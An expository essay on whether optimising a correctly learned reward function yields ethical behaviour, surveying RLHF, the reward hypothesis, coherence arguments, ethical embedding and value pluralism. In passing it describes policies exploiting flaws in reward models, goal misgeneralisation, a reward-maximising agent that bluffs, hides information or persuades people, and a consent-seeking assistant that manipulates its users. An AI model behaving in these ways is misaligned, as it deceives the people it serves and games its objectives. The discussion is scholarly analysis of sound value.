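# Whether a correctly learned reward function makes ethical behaviour follow from optimisation

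## What the claim says and the steps it needs

Reward learning is a family of methods for giving a machine an objective that nobody knows how to write down in full. The designers collect evidence of what people want, such as choices, ratings or demonstrations. They fit a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action, to this evidence and train the machine to make the total as large as possible. Chatbot developers routinely use the method, and some researchers see it as an answer to the much larger problem of making machines act ethically. If the reward function correctly captured what matters, a machine could act ethically simply by optimising it, without a separate list of moral rules.

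Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* reports an example from a lecture by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A domestic robot is looking after some hungry children, the fridge is empty, and the family cat is in view. If the robot's objective includes nutritional value but not sentimental value, cooking the cat may score well. On the hopeful view, a better objective would solve the problem. A robot that had learned how much the family loves the cat would leave it alone, without a special rule about pets.

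### Policy, return and regret

A robot like this one acts in steps. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its *policy*, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The same action can turn out differently on different days, so theorists score a policy by its expected return, J(π), which is the average of G over everything that might happen. An *optimal policy*, π*, is one with the highest expected return. *Regret* is how far another policy falls short of it:

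regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π)

Both terms use the true reward, meaning the reward function that would rank behaviour as it ought to be ranked, supposing that one exists.

Suppose the robot has three options, each with one effect now and one in the evening, and that γ is 0.9. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Action | Reward now | True reward later | True return | Learned reward later | Learned return |
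|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone a parent | −1 | 8 | 6.2 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Order groceries | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Cook the cat | 5 | −100 | −85 | 4 | 8.6 |

Phoning a parent is optimal under the true reward. A robot that orders groceries instead has a regret of 0.8, which the family would hardly notice. The learned reward matches the true one on five of the six entries but is wrong about cooking the cat, perhaps because the data contained no examples of it. This error gives cooking the cat the highest learned reward, so a robot that maximises the learned reward does it, with a regret of 91.2.

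### Learning a reward, then training on it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from the AI company DeepMind, separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A person gives feedback on the machine's behaviour, a reward model converts the feedback into scores, and a policy is trained to maximise the scores. The person never has to demonstrate the task. The agenda assumes that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing one, just as a reader can recognise a good novel without being able to write one.

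With language models the feedback usually consists of comparisons. Someone sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To get from picks to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the picks arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give it in this form:

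P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. If the robot's owner compared phoning with ordering groceries, and the returns in the table were used as r, the gap of 0.8 would mean that she picks phoning about 69 per cent of the time. Fitting the reward model starts from the recorded choices instead, and an algorithm searches for the reward function that makes them most probable. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change the predictions. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another without showing whether either is acceptable.

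The developers then train the policy on the learned reward. They could push for the highest score and nothing else, but Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may then exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The standard objective includes a brake:

expected learned reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy, typically the same model before this stage, and τ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Fitting a reward model to comparisons and then training the policy on it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In practice, developers using RLHF deliberately stop short of the unrestrained maximisation that the claim describes.

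### Four meanings of "correct"

People may call a learned reward correct by any of four standards, and a reward can meet one standard but fail the next.

The least demanding standard is that the model predicts the choices people made, both in the training data and in data the developers held back for testing. The learned reward in the table meets this standard if the test data included no cooked cats. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why passing such a test offers limited assurance. The test covers only the situations in its data, and optimising the reward necessarily takes the policy into others. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same observation and concludes that it is often better to regard a reward function as a proxy that is optimised in place of the true objective.

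Accuracy everywhere is a much taller order. It requires the right scores in every situation the machine could reach, including those that its own actions bring about. It does not require the same numbers. Skalse and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they put all policies in the same order, and closeness of the numbers is a poor guide to that. Multiplying every reward by a million leaves the order alone. Flipping the signs of a very small reward function barely changes the numbers and reverses the order completely. In a given environment, only three kinds of change, alone or together, keep the order intact:

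- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same;
- potential shaping, a kind of bookkeeping that credits the machine for entering a state and debits it for leaving.

A reward model could predict every answer people would give and still misrepresent what they value, because answers are imperfect evidence of values. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that even with better models of how people choose, some gap remains because individuals differ and some confounding factors are hard to model. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy identify one distortion: reward functions often mix people's ends with their beliefs about how to reach them.

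An experiment with Atari games seems to show this happening. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) report that in Montezuma's Revenge the person giving feedback penalised deaths, which the game's scoring does not, and the agent learned a passive policy. Staying alive was presumably a means of getting further in the game, but the reward model rewarded it as an end in itself. "True reward" meant the game's score in that experiment and a randomly generated function in the simulations of Karwowski and colleagues. A technical result about true reward may therefore have no direct bearing on ethics, or even on what anyone values.

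The most demanding standard is that the reward match what is right. People can value foolish or cruel things, and an accurate record of their values would include those. Philosophers who write about AI distinguish the technical question of how to build a machine that reliably acts on a given set of values from the normative question of which values those should be. Data about human behaviour cannot settle the normative question alone, because the people in the data may be mistaken and somebody has to decide whose behaviour to include. Leike and colleagues set the normative question aside, including whose preferences the machine should follow, how it should trade them off and when it should disobey. They maintain that their approach suits any ethical outlook, given enough feedback.

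That neutrality is open to doubt, because the choice of technique may already favour some answers to the normative question. A machine that maximises a total fits most easily with theories such as utilitarianism, which judge acts by the sum of good they produce. It is less clear how to train a machine to respect rights that no amount of good may override.

### True by definition, and why that settles little

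The claim is true by definition if "correctly learned" means meeting the strictest standard in every situation. If a reward function ranks all available policies exactly as they ought to be ranked, and the machine follows the policy with the highest expected return, then no available policy is better and the regret is zero. This follows from the meaning of "optimal" alone and requires no assumptions about machines or morals.

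Leike and colleagues give an existence proof for a version of this claim. It starts from the set H of all histories, meaning complete records of what the machine observed and did, in which the machine behaved as it should. If H contains at least one history, good behaviour is optimal under a reward function that rewards the machine every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Any optimal policy for that reward function then stays within H with probability 1.

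The proof works, but it moves the difficulty into specifying H, because whoever does so must already be able to tell, for every possible course of events, whether the machine behaved well. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this and list what would be required in practice. The reward model must be able to represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly. Training must then produce behaviour close enough to H. A critic of the claim can accept the proof and still dispute any of these requirements.

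The last item matters because training may not produce the optimal policy. The reward function and the environment determine which policy is optimal, but training reaches a policy through many small adjustments, and it may stall early or never try the actions that would have scored best. Leike and colleagues call the resulting difference the reward-result gap, and they accept that it can appear even when the reward is correct.

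Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes the same distinction in his definitions in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. He calls an objective "outer aligned" if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, has aims that would lead to nothing people judge bad. This is a property of the objective alone. To infer good conduct, he also requires that the trained system's behaviour show aims that fit its training objective, and that the system pursue those aims competently in unfamiliar circumstances. In the discussion under the essay, he grants that a reward function written for training may not be well defined over the whole world. If it isn't, "accurate everywhere" has no clear meaning for that function.

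### The five steps and who denies them

The claim depends on five steps, all of which must hold: from human data to what people value, from what people value to what is right, from what is right to a reward function, from the reward function to a trained policy, and from the policy to conduct in new situations.

Russell objects to the beginning of the chain, because he thinks no estimate of human preferences should be treated as the finished objective. He accepts that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, but he wants it to start out uncertain what they are and to learn about them from human behaviour. The robot facing the empty fridge would then call the mother and ask whether cat is acceptable. Russell does not present this as a complete solution, and he also imagines robots that delay a flight to suit their owner's dinner plans, or abandon the family to help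 poor people in Sudan. Whether observation could ever identify the right reward is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of reward functions from behaviour.

Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, disputes the next two steps. He challenges the step from values to what is right by citing David Hume's argument that facts alone never entail an "ought". A recorded choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and the record looks the same in each case. The step from what is right to a reward function puts everything on a single scale. Spizzirri challenges it by citing the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure.

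Berlin's argument is the more damaging of the two, if it is sound. A designer can bridge Hume's gap by openly adopting a moral assumption, but no assumption about weights helps if there are no correct weights to find. Spizzirri thinks the same problem applies to machines that remain uncertain, because the premise that people have a utility function to estimate is a value judgement. But he opposes only objectives that have stopped changing, and he thinks even these are often adequate for limited tools under outside monitoring.

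Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on reinforcement learning theory, denies the step from reward function to trained policy. In *Reward is not the optimization target* he argues that reward strengthens the computations that earn it, and that a system need not come to value reward itself. A robot rewarded for putting trash in the bin may come to care about trash rather than reward. Leike and colleagues say an advantage of their approach is that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. If Turner is right, understanding even a perfect reward function would not be enough to know what the trained system is pursuing. His argument covers only some training methods, but they include proximal policy optimisation, one of the most widely used algorithms in RLHF.

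A later essay by Turner extends the criticism to the whole strategy. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), describes the strategy as capturing what we want in a training objective, training the AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that each stage involves a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

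Whether a trained policy behaves well in new situations is largely a question for experiment. A system can behave well throughout training and then competently pursue a different goal when circumstances change, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Spizzirri adds the conceptual difficulty that a widely used machine can change what the words in its objective mean. He imagines an assistant trained to obtain its users' consent before doing anything consequential. Over time, the users grow attached to it and approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still has their explicit approval, which was all "consent" meant when it was trained.

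## The case that a correct reward function is enough

A machine could learn good conduct without a reward function, by copying people who behave well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), a paper on extracting a reward function from observed behaviour, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave a reason for learning the reward function instead, calling it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this phrase when it introduces the subject.

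For a robot that tidies a kitchen, a copied policy is a long list of movements, such as turning left at the table, going forward a metre and lowering the plate. If the family moves the dishwasher, much of the list is wrong. The reward might be one point for each clean plate in the cupboard and minus ten for each broken one. It is short, it still applies after the dishwasher moves, and the robot can work out new movements from it. Similarly, a polite guest takes her shoes off in one house and keeps them on in another. A machine that only copied what she did in the first house would get the second one wrong. If it had learned that she wants to avoid offending her hosts, it might get both right.

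In this argument, a learned reward function is "correct" if it is the one that drives the demonstrator's behaviour. Whether that function can be identified from behaviour is a separate problem, since many reward functions can fit the same policy.

### Writing goals as rewards

The argument also works only if a reward function can express the goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in his *reward hypothesis* that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time.

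Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward function can reproduce the preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
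- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and cake to the same flip between coffee and cake.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, which depends only on that experience.

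John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice supplies the first four. Together they guarantee a *utility function* u, which gives a number to each whole history and ranks gambles by their average. Turning this into a reward is then easy in principle, because the designer can pay the machine at each step for the change in u. But working out that payment may require remembering everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom removes the need for this memory. It guarantees a reward r that depends only on the latest observation and action, which Bowling and colleagues write t:

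u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The last axiom rules out, for example, a case where delivering a parcel matters only if the robot promised to deliver it. Without a promise, delivering and not delivering are equally good, so the gap in value between them is zero. Adding a promise to the start of both histories creates a gap, which no factor γ can produce from zero. The designer can fix this by including a record of outstanding promises in what the robot observes. A correct reward may therefore depend on what the robot observes as well as on the numbers assigned to those observations.

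This result strongly supports the hopeful view. If a designer's moral preferences satisfy the axioms, a suitable reward function exists, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing it from those preferences. But "correct" here means ranking policies as the designer would, whatever the designer's preferences are. The axioms are also open to dispute as an account of ethics because they exclude goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

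### From a reward to the ability to pursue it

A machine with the right goal also has to be competent. It may need to notice that someone is upset, or foresee that a favour to one person will hurt another. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue that designers need not train such abilities one by one. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Sutton is a co-author, but the paper distinguishes this hypothesis from his reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent goals.

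*Reward is enough* (2021) gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well in a real household, the robot would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where things are. It would also need enough language to predict a mess from a conversation, and enough social skill to encourage young children to make less of one. Another example is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded it for either. The paper offers no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn this way, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes its reliance on a single number as the reward.

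If Silver and colleagues are right, a machine with a correct moral reward would acquire the social understanding it needs as a by-product. But their hypothesis is about abilities, and the same abilities would be equally useful for maximising a bad reward. They imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to persuade people to help, invent new technologies or build a corporation. They also note that an agent may need to bluff and hide information when its environment contains other learning agents. On their account, intelligence depends fairly little on which reward is chosen, so whether the intelligent behaviour is good depends on the reward.

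### Ambitious value learning

The most sweeping version of the hope concerns machines far more capable than people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, calls it *ambitious value learning*, which means learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour and having a machine maximise it. *What is ambitious value learning?* calls this ambitious because a machine that maximises what people care about could make the world better for them than they could themselves, whereas one that imitates people can at best match them.

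In 2019 Shah reconstructed the argument that this is the only route to safety, in order to criticise it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People should not be able to exploit a machine much more intelligent than they are, because it could find and repair any weakness that they could find.
2. A machine that cannot be exploited must look as if it maximises expected utility.
3. Maximising a utility function that is even slightly wrong can lead to catastrophe.
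4. What people value is complicated, so getting the function right is difficult.

On this argument, mathematics determines everything about a superintelligent machine except its utility function. Since designers can influence only that function, they must get it right, and learning it from data looks more promising than writing it by hand.

The second step rests on what philosophers call coherence arguments. Suppose a robot would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and another to swap juice for tea. A trader could sell it all three swaps, leaving it with its original drink and three pennies poorer. A robot whose preferences can be represented by a utility function would never pay for all three swaps.

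Shah's objection, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, is that looking like a utility maximiser is no constraint at all. Take any policy whatever and define a utility function over histories h and actions a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can score higher. A robot that only twitches therefore perfectly maximises some utility function. Nobody can exploit it either, because it has no evident preferences to exploit. An intelligent and coherent machine is therefore not necessarily pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense.

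The objection also weakens the third step. If a utility function gives each history a 1 or a 0, it might wrongly give a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is then slightly wrong, but maximising it need not be catastrophic. The fear of small errors makes more sense when they concern large matters, such as whether people care that their experiences are real.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence still pushes machines towards having goals. Training can add to this pressure, because scoring a system on later outcomes penalises it for repeatedly returning to where it started. Shah's position is compatible with much of this. He thinks that a machine maximising an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, and he accepts that people may well build goal-directed machines.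 But he argues that this would be their choice, and that they could try other designs, such as machines that learn and follow human norms.

Designers can influence more than the utility function, but this does not undermine the claim that a machine maximising the right function would behave well, because that claim assumes a maximiser from the start. Shah's construction even seems to support the claim, since applying it to a policy of ideal conduct produces a utility function under which that conduct is optimal. Silver and colleagues likewise accept that, in principle, a specially chosen reward can encode any behaviour.

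A function built this way has the same drawback as Leike and colleagues' existence proof, because whoever writes it down must already know how the machine should behave. It also lacks the compactness that led Ng and Russell to prefer rewards to policies. The hopeful view depends on a reward function that is simple enough to learn and still correct in situations its designers never considered, and coherence arguments give no reason to expect one.

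Shah thinks that even success at ambitious value learning would not make a machine safe. It would solve what he calls the specification problem, which is how to define the behaviour we want. A "correct" reward function here is one that captures what people care about in every situation, and to make that conceivable he allows unlimited computing power and data. The designers may, for instance, put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do. He notes that these assumptions remove several practical problems, including machines that act before their estimate of the reward function has settled and distribution shift that makes the learned function invalid.

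### A reward with two moral parts

Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral considerations into machines, have made the claim on a smaller scale and proved a version of it. An early proposal is *Reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decision making*, by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016). Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, count it among proposals that add a reward function to encourage ethical behaviour. They divide the work into *reward specification*, which encodes ethical knowledge as a reward, and *ethical embedding*, which builds that reward into the environment where the machine learns its ordinary task. They write that if designers carry out both correctly, "the agent then will behave ethically".

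They do not learn the reward from people because, they argue, watching people may teach a machine human habits rather than ethics, and some norms must hold without exception. For example, a robot sent to buy something should never steal it. In their work, a correct reward function is one that is faithful to a moral value the designers have stated in advance. They leave open which moral theory the designers should choose.

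A moral value in their sense has two parts. One is a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges an action. The other is an evaluation function E, which rates actions from −1, strongly against the value, to +1, strongly in favour of it. They need both because some acts, such as charity, are good without being duties, and a list of duties and prohibitions would not distinguish them from acts that are merely allowed. Each part becomes a reward for taking action a in state s:

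R_N(s, a) = −1 for each norm that the action breaks

R_E(s, a) = E(a) if the action is praiseworthy, and 0 otherwise

The ethical reward is the sum R_N + R_E. Acts that are blameworthy but permitted score zero, because the designers do not want to restrict the machine more than the norms do.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if it never incurs a penalty and earns as much praise as any policy could. They prove that, if at least one such policy exists, every policy that maximises the ethical reward, which is the sum of penalties and praise, is ethical. An ethical policy achieves the best possible result on both parts at once, so any policy that maximises the sum must do the same.

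The theorem covers only cases where some policy both respects the norm and earns the most praise. In other cases, maximising the ethical reward can mean breaking the norm. Suppose a robot could earn one point of praise for treating each of two patients, but only by breaking into a locked pharmacy, at a penalty of one point. Breaking in scores +1 overall and leaving the door alone scores 0, so the robot maximises its ethical reward by breaking in.

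### How large the ethical weight must be

The machine also has a job to do, with its own reward R₀. Embedding combines the two:

total reward = R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E)

The weight w determines how much ethics counts against the job. In an invented example, a machine earns 10 for littering, which saves time, and 7 for using the bin. Littering also breaks a norm, which carries a penalty of 1 × w, so its total is 10 − w. Using the bin earns no bonus, so its total stays at 7. If w is 2, the machine litters because littering is worth 8. If w is 3, the two choices tie, and using the bin is the only optimal choice when w is above 3.

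Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if the environment is finite and an ethical policy is possible, there is always a weight above which every optimal policy is ethical and does the job as well as any ethical policy can. Each policy's total return, plotted against the weight w, is a straight line that starts at its return from the job and has its ethical return as its slope. The best ethical policy has the steepest slope and starts highest among the policies that share that slope. As w increases, its line therefore eventually rises above the line of every worse policy and stays there. Only finitely many policies need to be compared, so a single weight is high enough for all of them.

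A finite penalty for breaking a norm partly answers the worry that a machine which maximises a total cannot respect rights that no amount of good may override. The continuity axiom rules out giving a norm absolute priority over everything else. But if there is a limit to what the machine can gain by breaking the norm, a penalty above that limit will produce the same conduct as an absolute rule. The penalty works only while the limit holds. For example, if littering came to earn 15 and not littering earned 7, a machine with a penalty of 4 for littering would litter, because it would still get 11.

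To find the weight in a larger problem, the designers run an algorithm:

1. Add the ethical reward to the environment as a second objective, separate from the job.
2. Compute the *convex hull*, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one weighting of the two objectives.
3. Pick out the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical returns.
4. Find the weight at which the more ethical of the two overtakes the other.
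5. Train the machine on the combined reward, with a weight just above that point.

### The Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues test this in a small simulated world, the Public Civility Game. Two agents are heading to their destinations, and one of them, the learner, finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but hurts the other agent if it lands on them, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The learner receives 20 for being at its destination and −1 at any other time. The ethical reward deducts 1 for hitting the other agent and adds 1 for using the bin. The game permits throwing garbage aside if it hits nobody, which is a looser standard than most people would mean by "civility".

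Three policies are each optimal at some weight. The unethical policy throws the garbage without regard for the other agent. The "regimented" policy obeys the norm but does not earn all the available praise, and the ethical policy takes the garbage to the bin. The first two columns of figures come from the paper, and the totals follow from them.

| Policy | Return from the job | Ethical return | Total at w = 4 | Total at w = 6 | Total at w = 8 |
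|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.50 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.91 | 2.15 | 2.39 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.55 | 2.03 | 2.51 |

The unethical policy is best at weights up to about 5.2, the regimented one between about 5.2 and 7, and the ethical one above 7. The ethical policy earns only about an eighth as much from the job as the unethical one does.

The algorithm requires a weight just above 7, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose 7.1. They then train the learner with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The learner's returns settle within 1,500 episodes, and it ends up taking the garbage to the bin.

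The experiment confirms that the theory works where its conditions hold, but the chosen weight leaves little margin for error. At a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy is worth 2.294 and the regimented one 2.282, so a learner that fell short of the optimum by 0.012, about half a per cent, could end up with the regimented policy. That would be a mild failure, since the regimented policy hurts nobody. A higher weight would widen the margin, but the algorithm selects the lowest one that works so that the original task changes as little as possible.

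### What the guarantee assumes

The proof takes the norms as given. Designers have to specify which actions are prohibited and which are praiseworthy, and the machine learns only how to act on those specifications. This is manageable when the task involves only garbage and a bin. It would be much harder for a household robot, because its designers would need to recognise every relevant action in every state, including actions they might not think of, such as cooking the cat.

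The theorem also assumes that an ethical policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require norms that do not contradict one another, and they set aside genuine moral dilemmas. They justify this with Russell's argument that, where there are good arguments for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. The pharmacy example suggests that this justification does not cover every conflict. A norm can conflict with a praiseworthy act without creating a true dilemma, because one option may be clearly better, yet the theorem does not guarantee that the machine will choose it.

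The environment has to be finite, and in practice known and small. The weight depends on how much the machine could gain by misbehaving, and calculating that requires knowing the possible states and what each action leads to. Nobody can do that calculation for a chatbot talking to the public. A designer could choose an enormous weight to be safe, but without a bound on the possible gains this would be a guess. A machine with a very large penalty for a small breach might also neglect everything else to avoid it.

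Finally, learning must reach the optimum. Q-learning will do so in a small environment if it trains for long enough and keeps trying every action. The large neural networks behind current AI systems have no comparable guarantee.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues propose to relax some of these conditions in future work by ranking several moral values in advance, to settle which should prevail when their norms clash, and by studying environments with many agents or with people in them. Designers could also learn the ethical reward from human feedback, as RLHF does, instead of supplying the norms themselves. The embedding theorem would still apply, but "ethical" would then mean whatever the learned reward function scored as ethical, including anything it scored wrongly.

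## The case that ethics does not fit in a reward function

The embedding theorem starts from norms and scores that somebody has already written down. Several philosophers and computer scientists doubt that ethics can be expressed as a reward function, whether designers write it by hand or a machine learns it. Here a reward function is "correct" in the strictest sense, meaning that it ranks conduct as it ought to be ranked. The critics argue that data about people cannot supply such a ranking, that values do not fit on one scale, and that duties are not quantities to maximise.

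### From what people choose to what they should choose

Suppose a company shows 100 people two replies to a bad short story, one flattering and one candid, and 70 of them pick the flattering one. A reward model fitted to these choices will score flattery higher. The score accurately reflects what people chose, but it does not establish whether a chatbot ought to flatter writers, and neither would another 10,000 comparisons of the same sort. This is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", which Spizzirri finds in every method that learns from human behaviour.

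The usual reply is to assume a moral premise and use data to fill in the details. If the chatbot ought to give whatever reply most people pick, the data favour flattery. If it ought to give the reply people would pick when thoughtful and well informed, the designers might discount hasty choices, and the data might then favour candour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, lean towards a premise of the second kind. They would model people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a choice made after long thought counts for more than a quick one.

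This reply works, but it means that the machine learns only part of its ethics and the designers supply the rest. The designers cannot tell from the data whether the part they supplied is wrong, because both premises are consistent with the same 70 picks.

Spizzirri accepts that if objective moral facts exist, the task becomes one of estimation. But the designers would still need some way to tell whether their estimate matched the facts or only the biases of the people they sampled. He raises a similar problem for constructivism, the view that moral truths are whatever a certain rational procedure would produce. Philosophers disagree about the procedure, and designers cannot use data on behaviour to determine which of them is right.

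A written code of conduct and a human judge also depend on moral premises that no observation can prove, so none of this is an objection to reward functions in particular.

### Values with no common measure

Berlin's pluralism does threaten reward functions in particular. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking them equal. Adding $100 to her income in the second country would test this. If she had thought the options exactly equal, the extra money would make her prefer the second country. If she is still torn, she has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

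A utility function cannot represent such a gap. If it gives both options the same number, the extra $100 must make moving better. If it gives them different numbers, one option was already better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions can at best approximate what people prefer.

Defenders of utility functions answer that anyone with gaps in their preferences is open to exploitation. Suppose the woman has a place in the second country with the extra $100. She agrees to swap it for staying, since neither is better, and then to swap staying for a place without the $100. Each swap seemed acceptable, but together they cost her $100. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, drawing on work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned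 down. She would then refuse the second swap, but she has to remember what she has turned down.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference shows which option a person favours but not why. Without the reason, a machine may extend the preference to new cases in ways the person would reject. They hold that people judge options by several distinct values, then try to weigh those values against one another in context before deciding. They consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to do this weighing. They argue that a general assistant should instead follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected.

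### A circle of better worlds

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from population ethics, which compares worlds containing different numbers of people. He borrows several theorems from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Some made-up numbers illustrate the simplest one. World A contains 1,000 people with excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100.

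1. Raise those people to 101 and add a million others at 1, whose lives are just worth living. This harms nobody, so the new world is no worse than A.
2. Give everyone a welfare of 2. Total welfare nearly doubles and the inequality disappears, so this world is at least as good as the one before.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is plainly an improvement.
4. Compare the result with A. Its inhabitants have lives barely worth living, while those in A have excellent ones, so A is at least as good.

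The first three judgements imply that the last world is better than A, but the fourth is that it is not, so no complete ranking of worlds can be consistent with all four. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as tools for rationing medical care, should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense.

He adds that learning the function from people would not help, because their choices would contain the same conflict. Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of raters agree with the judgement at each of the four steps. No set of rewards can reproduce these circular preferences, and the Bradley-Terry model fits them best by giving all four worlds the same reward. It would then predict an even split on every comparison instead of the actual 80–20 split.

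The theorem shows that a correct ranking would have to violate at least one of four plausible judgements, but such a ranking could still exist, and some philosophers are willing to give up the fourth judgement. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree about it so widely. That is a reason for caution about written rules as much as about rewards.

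He proposes a *partial ordering*, which leaves some pairs of worlds unranked. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in the circle must be uncertain. If only the fourth were uncertain, the other three would together imply that the last world is better than A, which would settle the fourth.

### Acting without weights

Designers can also give a machine a separate reward for each value, without adding them up. An option is then ruled out only if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The remaining options form the *Pareto frontier*. Spizzirri regards this as a real improvement but thinks it only postpones the problem. The machine must eventually pick one option from the frontier, and that requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a person to decide.

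Something beyond the scores does have to make the choice, but it need not be a set of weights. Suppose a program that moderates a website scores its options like this:

| Option | Free expression | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up | 9 | 2 |
| Add a warning | 7 | 5 |
| Remove the post | 2 | 9 |

Under a rule that requires a safety score of at least 5 and then maximises free expression, the warning is the best option. It is also the best option under equal weights, with a total of 12 against 11 for each alternative. But if leaving the post up scored 20 for free expression, equal weights would favour leaving it up, while the rule would still favour the warning. Using the rule requires a judgement about how much safety is enough, but not a rate at which safety trades for expression.

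Arbitrary choice is also less damaging than Spizzirri suggests. If two options really have no common measure, neither is better, so a machine that takes either one has not made a mistake. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011), a paper on the limits of consequentialism, defends the underlying principle that an option is among the best if no alternative is better, even if some alternatives cannot be compared with it.

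A machine used by millions of people makes the same choice many times, so an arbitrary habit becomes a policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before those people have formed a preference. Eckersley lists other ways to act when the ranking does not settle a choice, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but he considers none of them ideal.

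Pluralism therefore requires the designer to add a rule for choosing, though not to bring back the weights. Picking that rule is itself a moral decision. A machine with several rewards and such a rule is no longer simply maximising a learned reward function, so the original claim has to change to cover it.

### The specification trap

Spizzirri combines the arguments from Hume and Berlin with a third, and calls the result the specification trap. He set it out in December 2025 and revised it in April 2026. The third argument, which underlies his example of the consent-seeking assistant, is that any fixed encoding of values will fail to fit situations that the machine itself creates.

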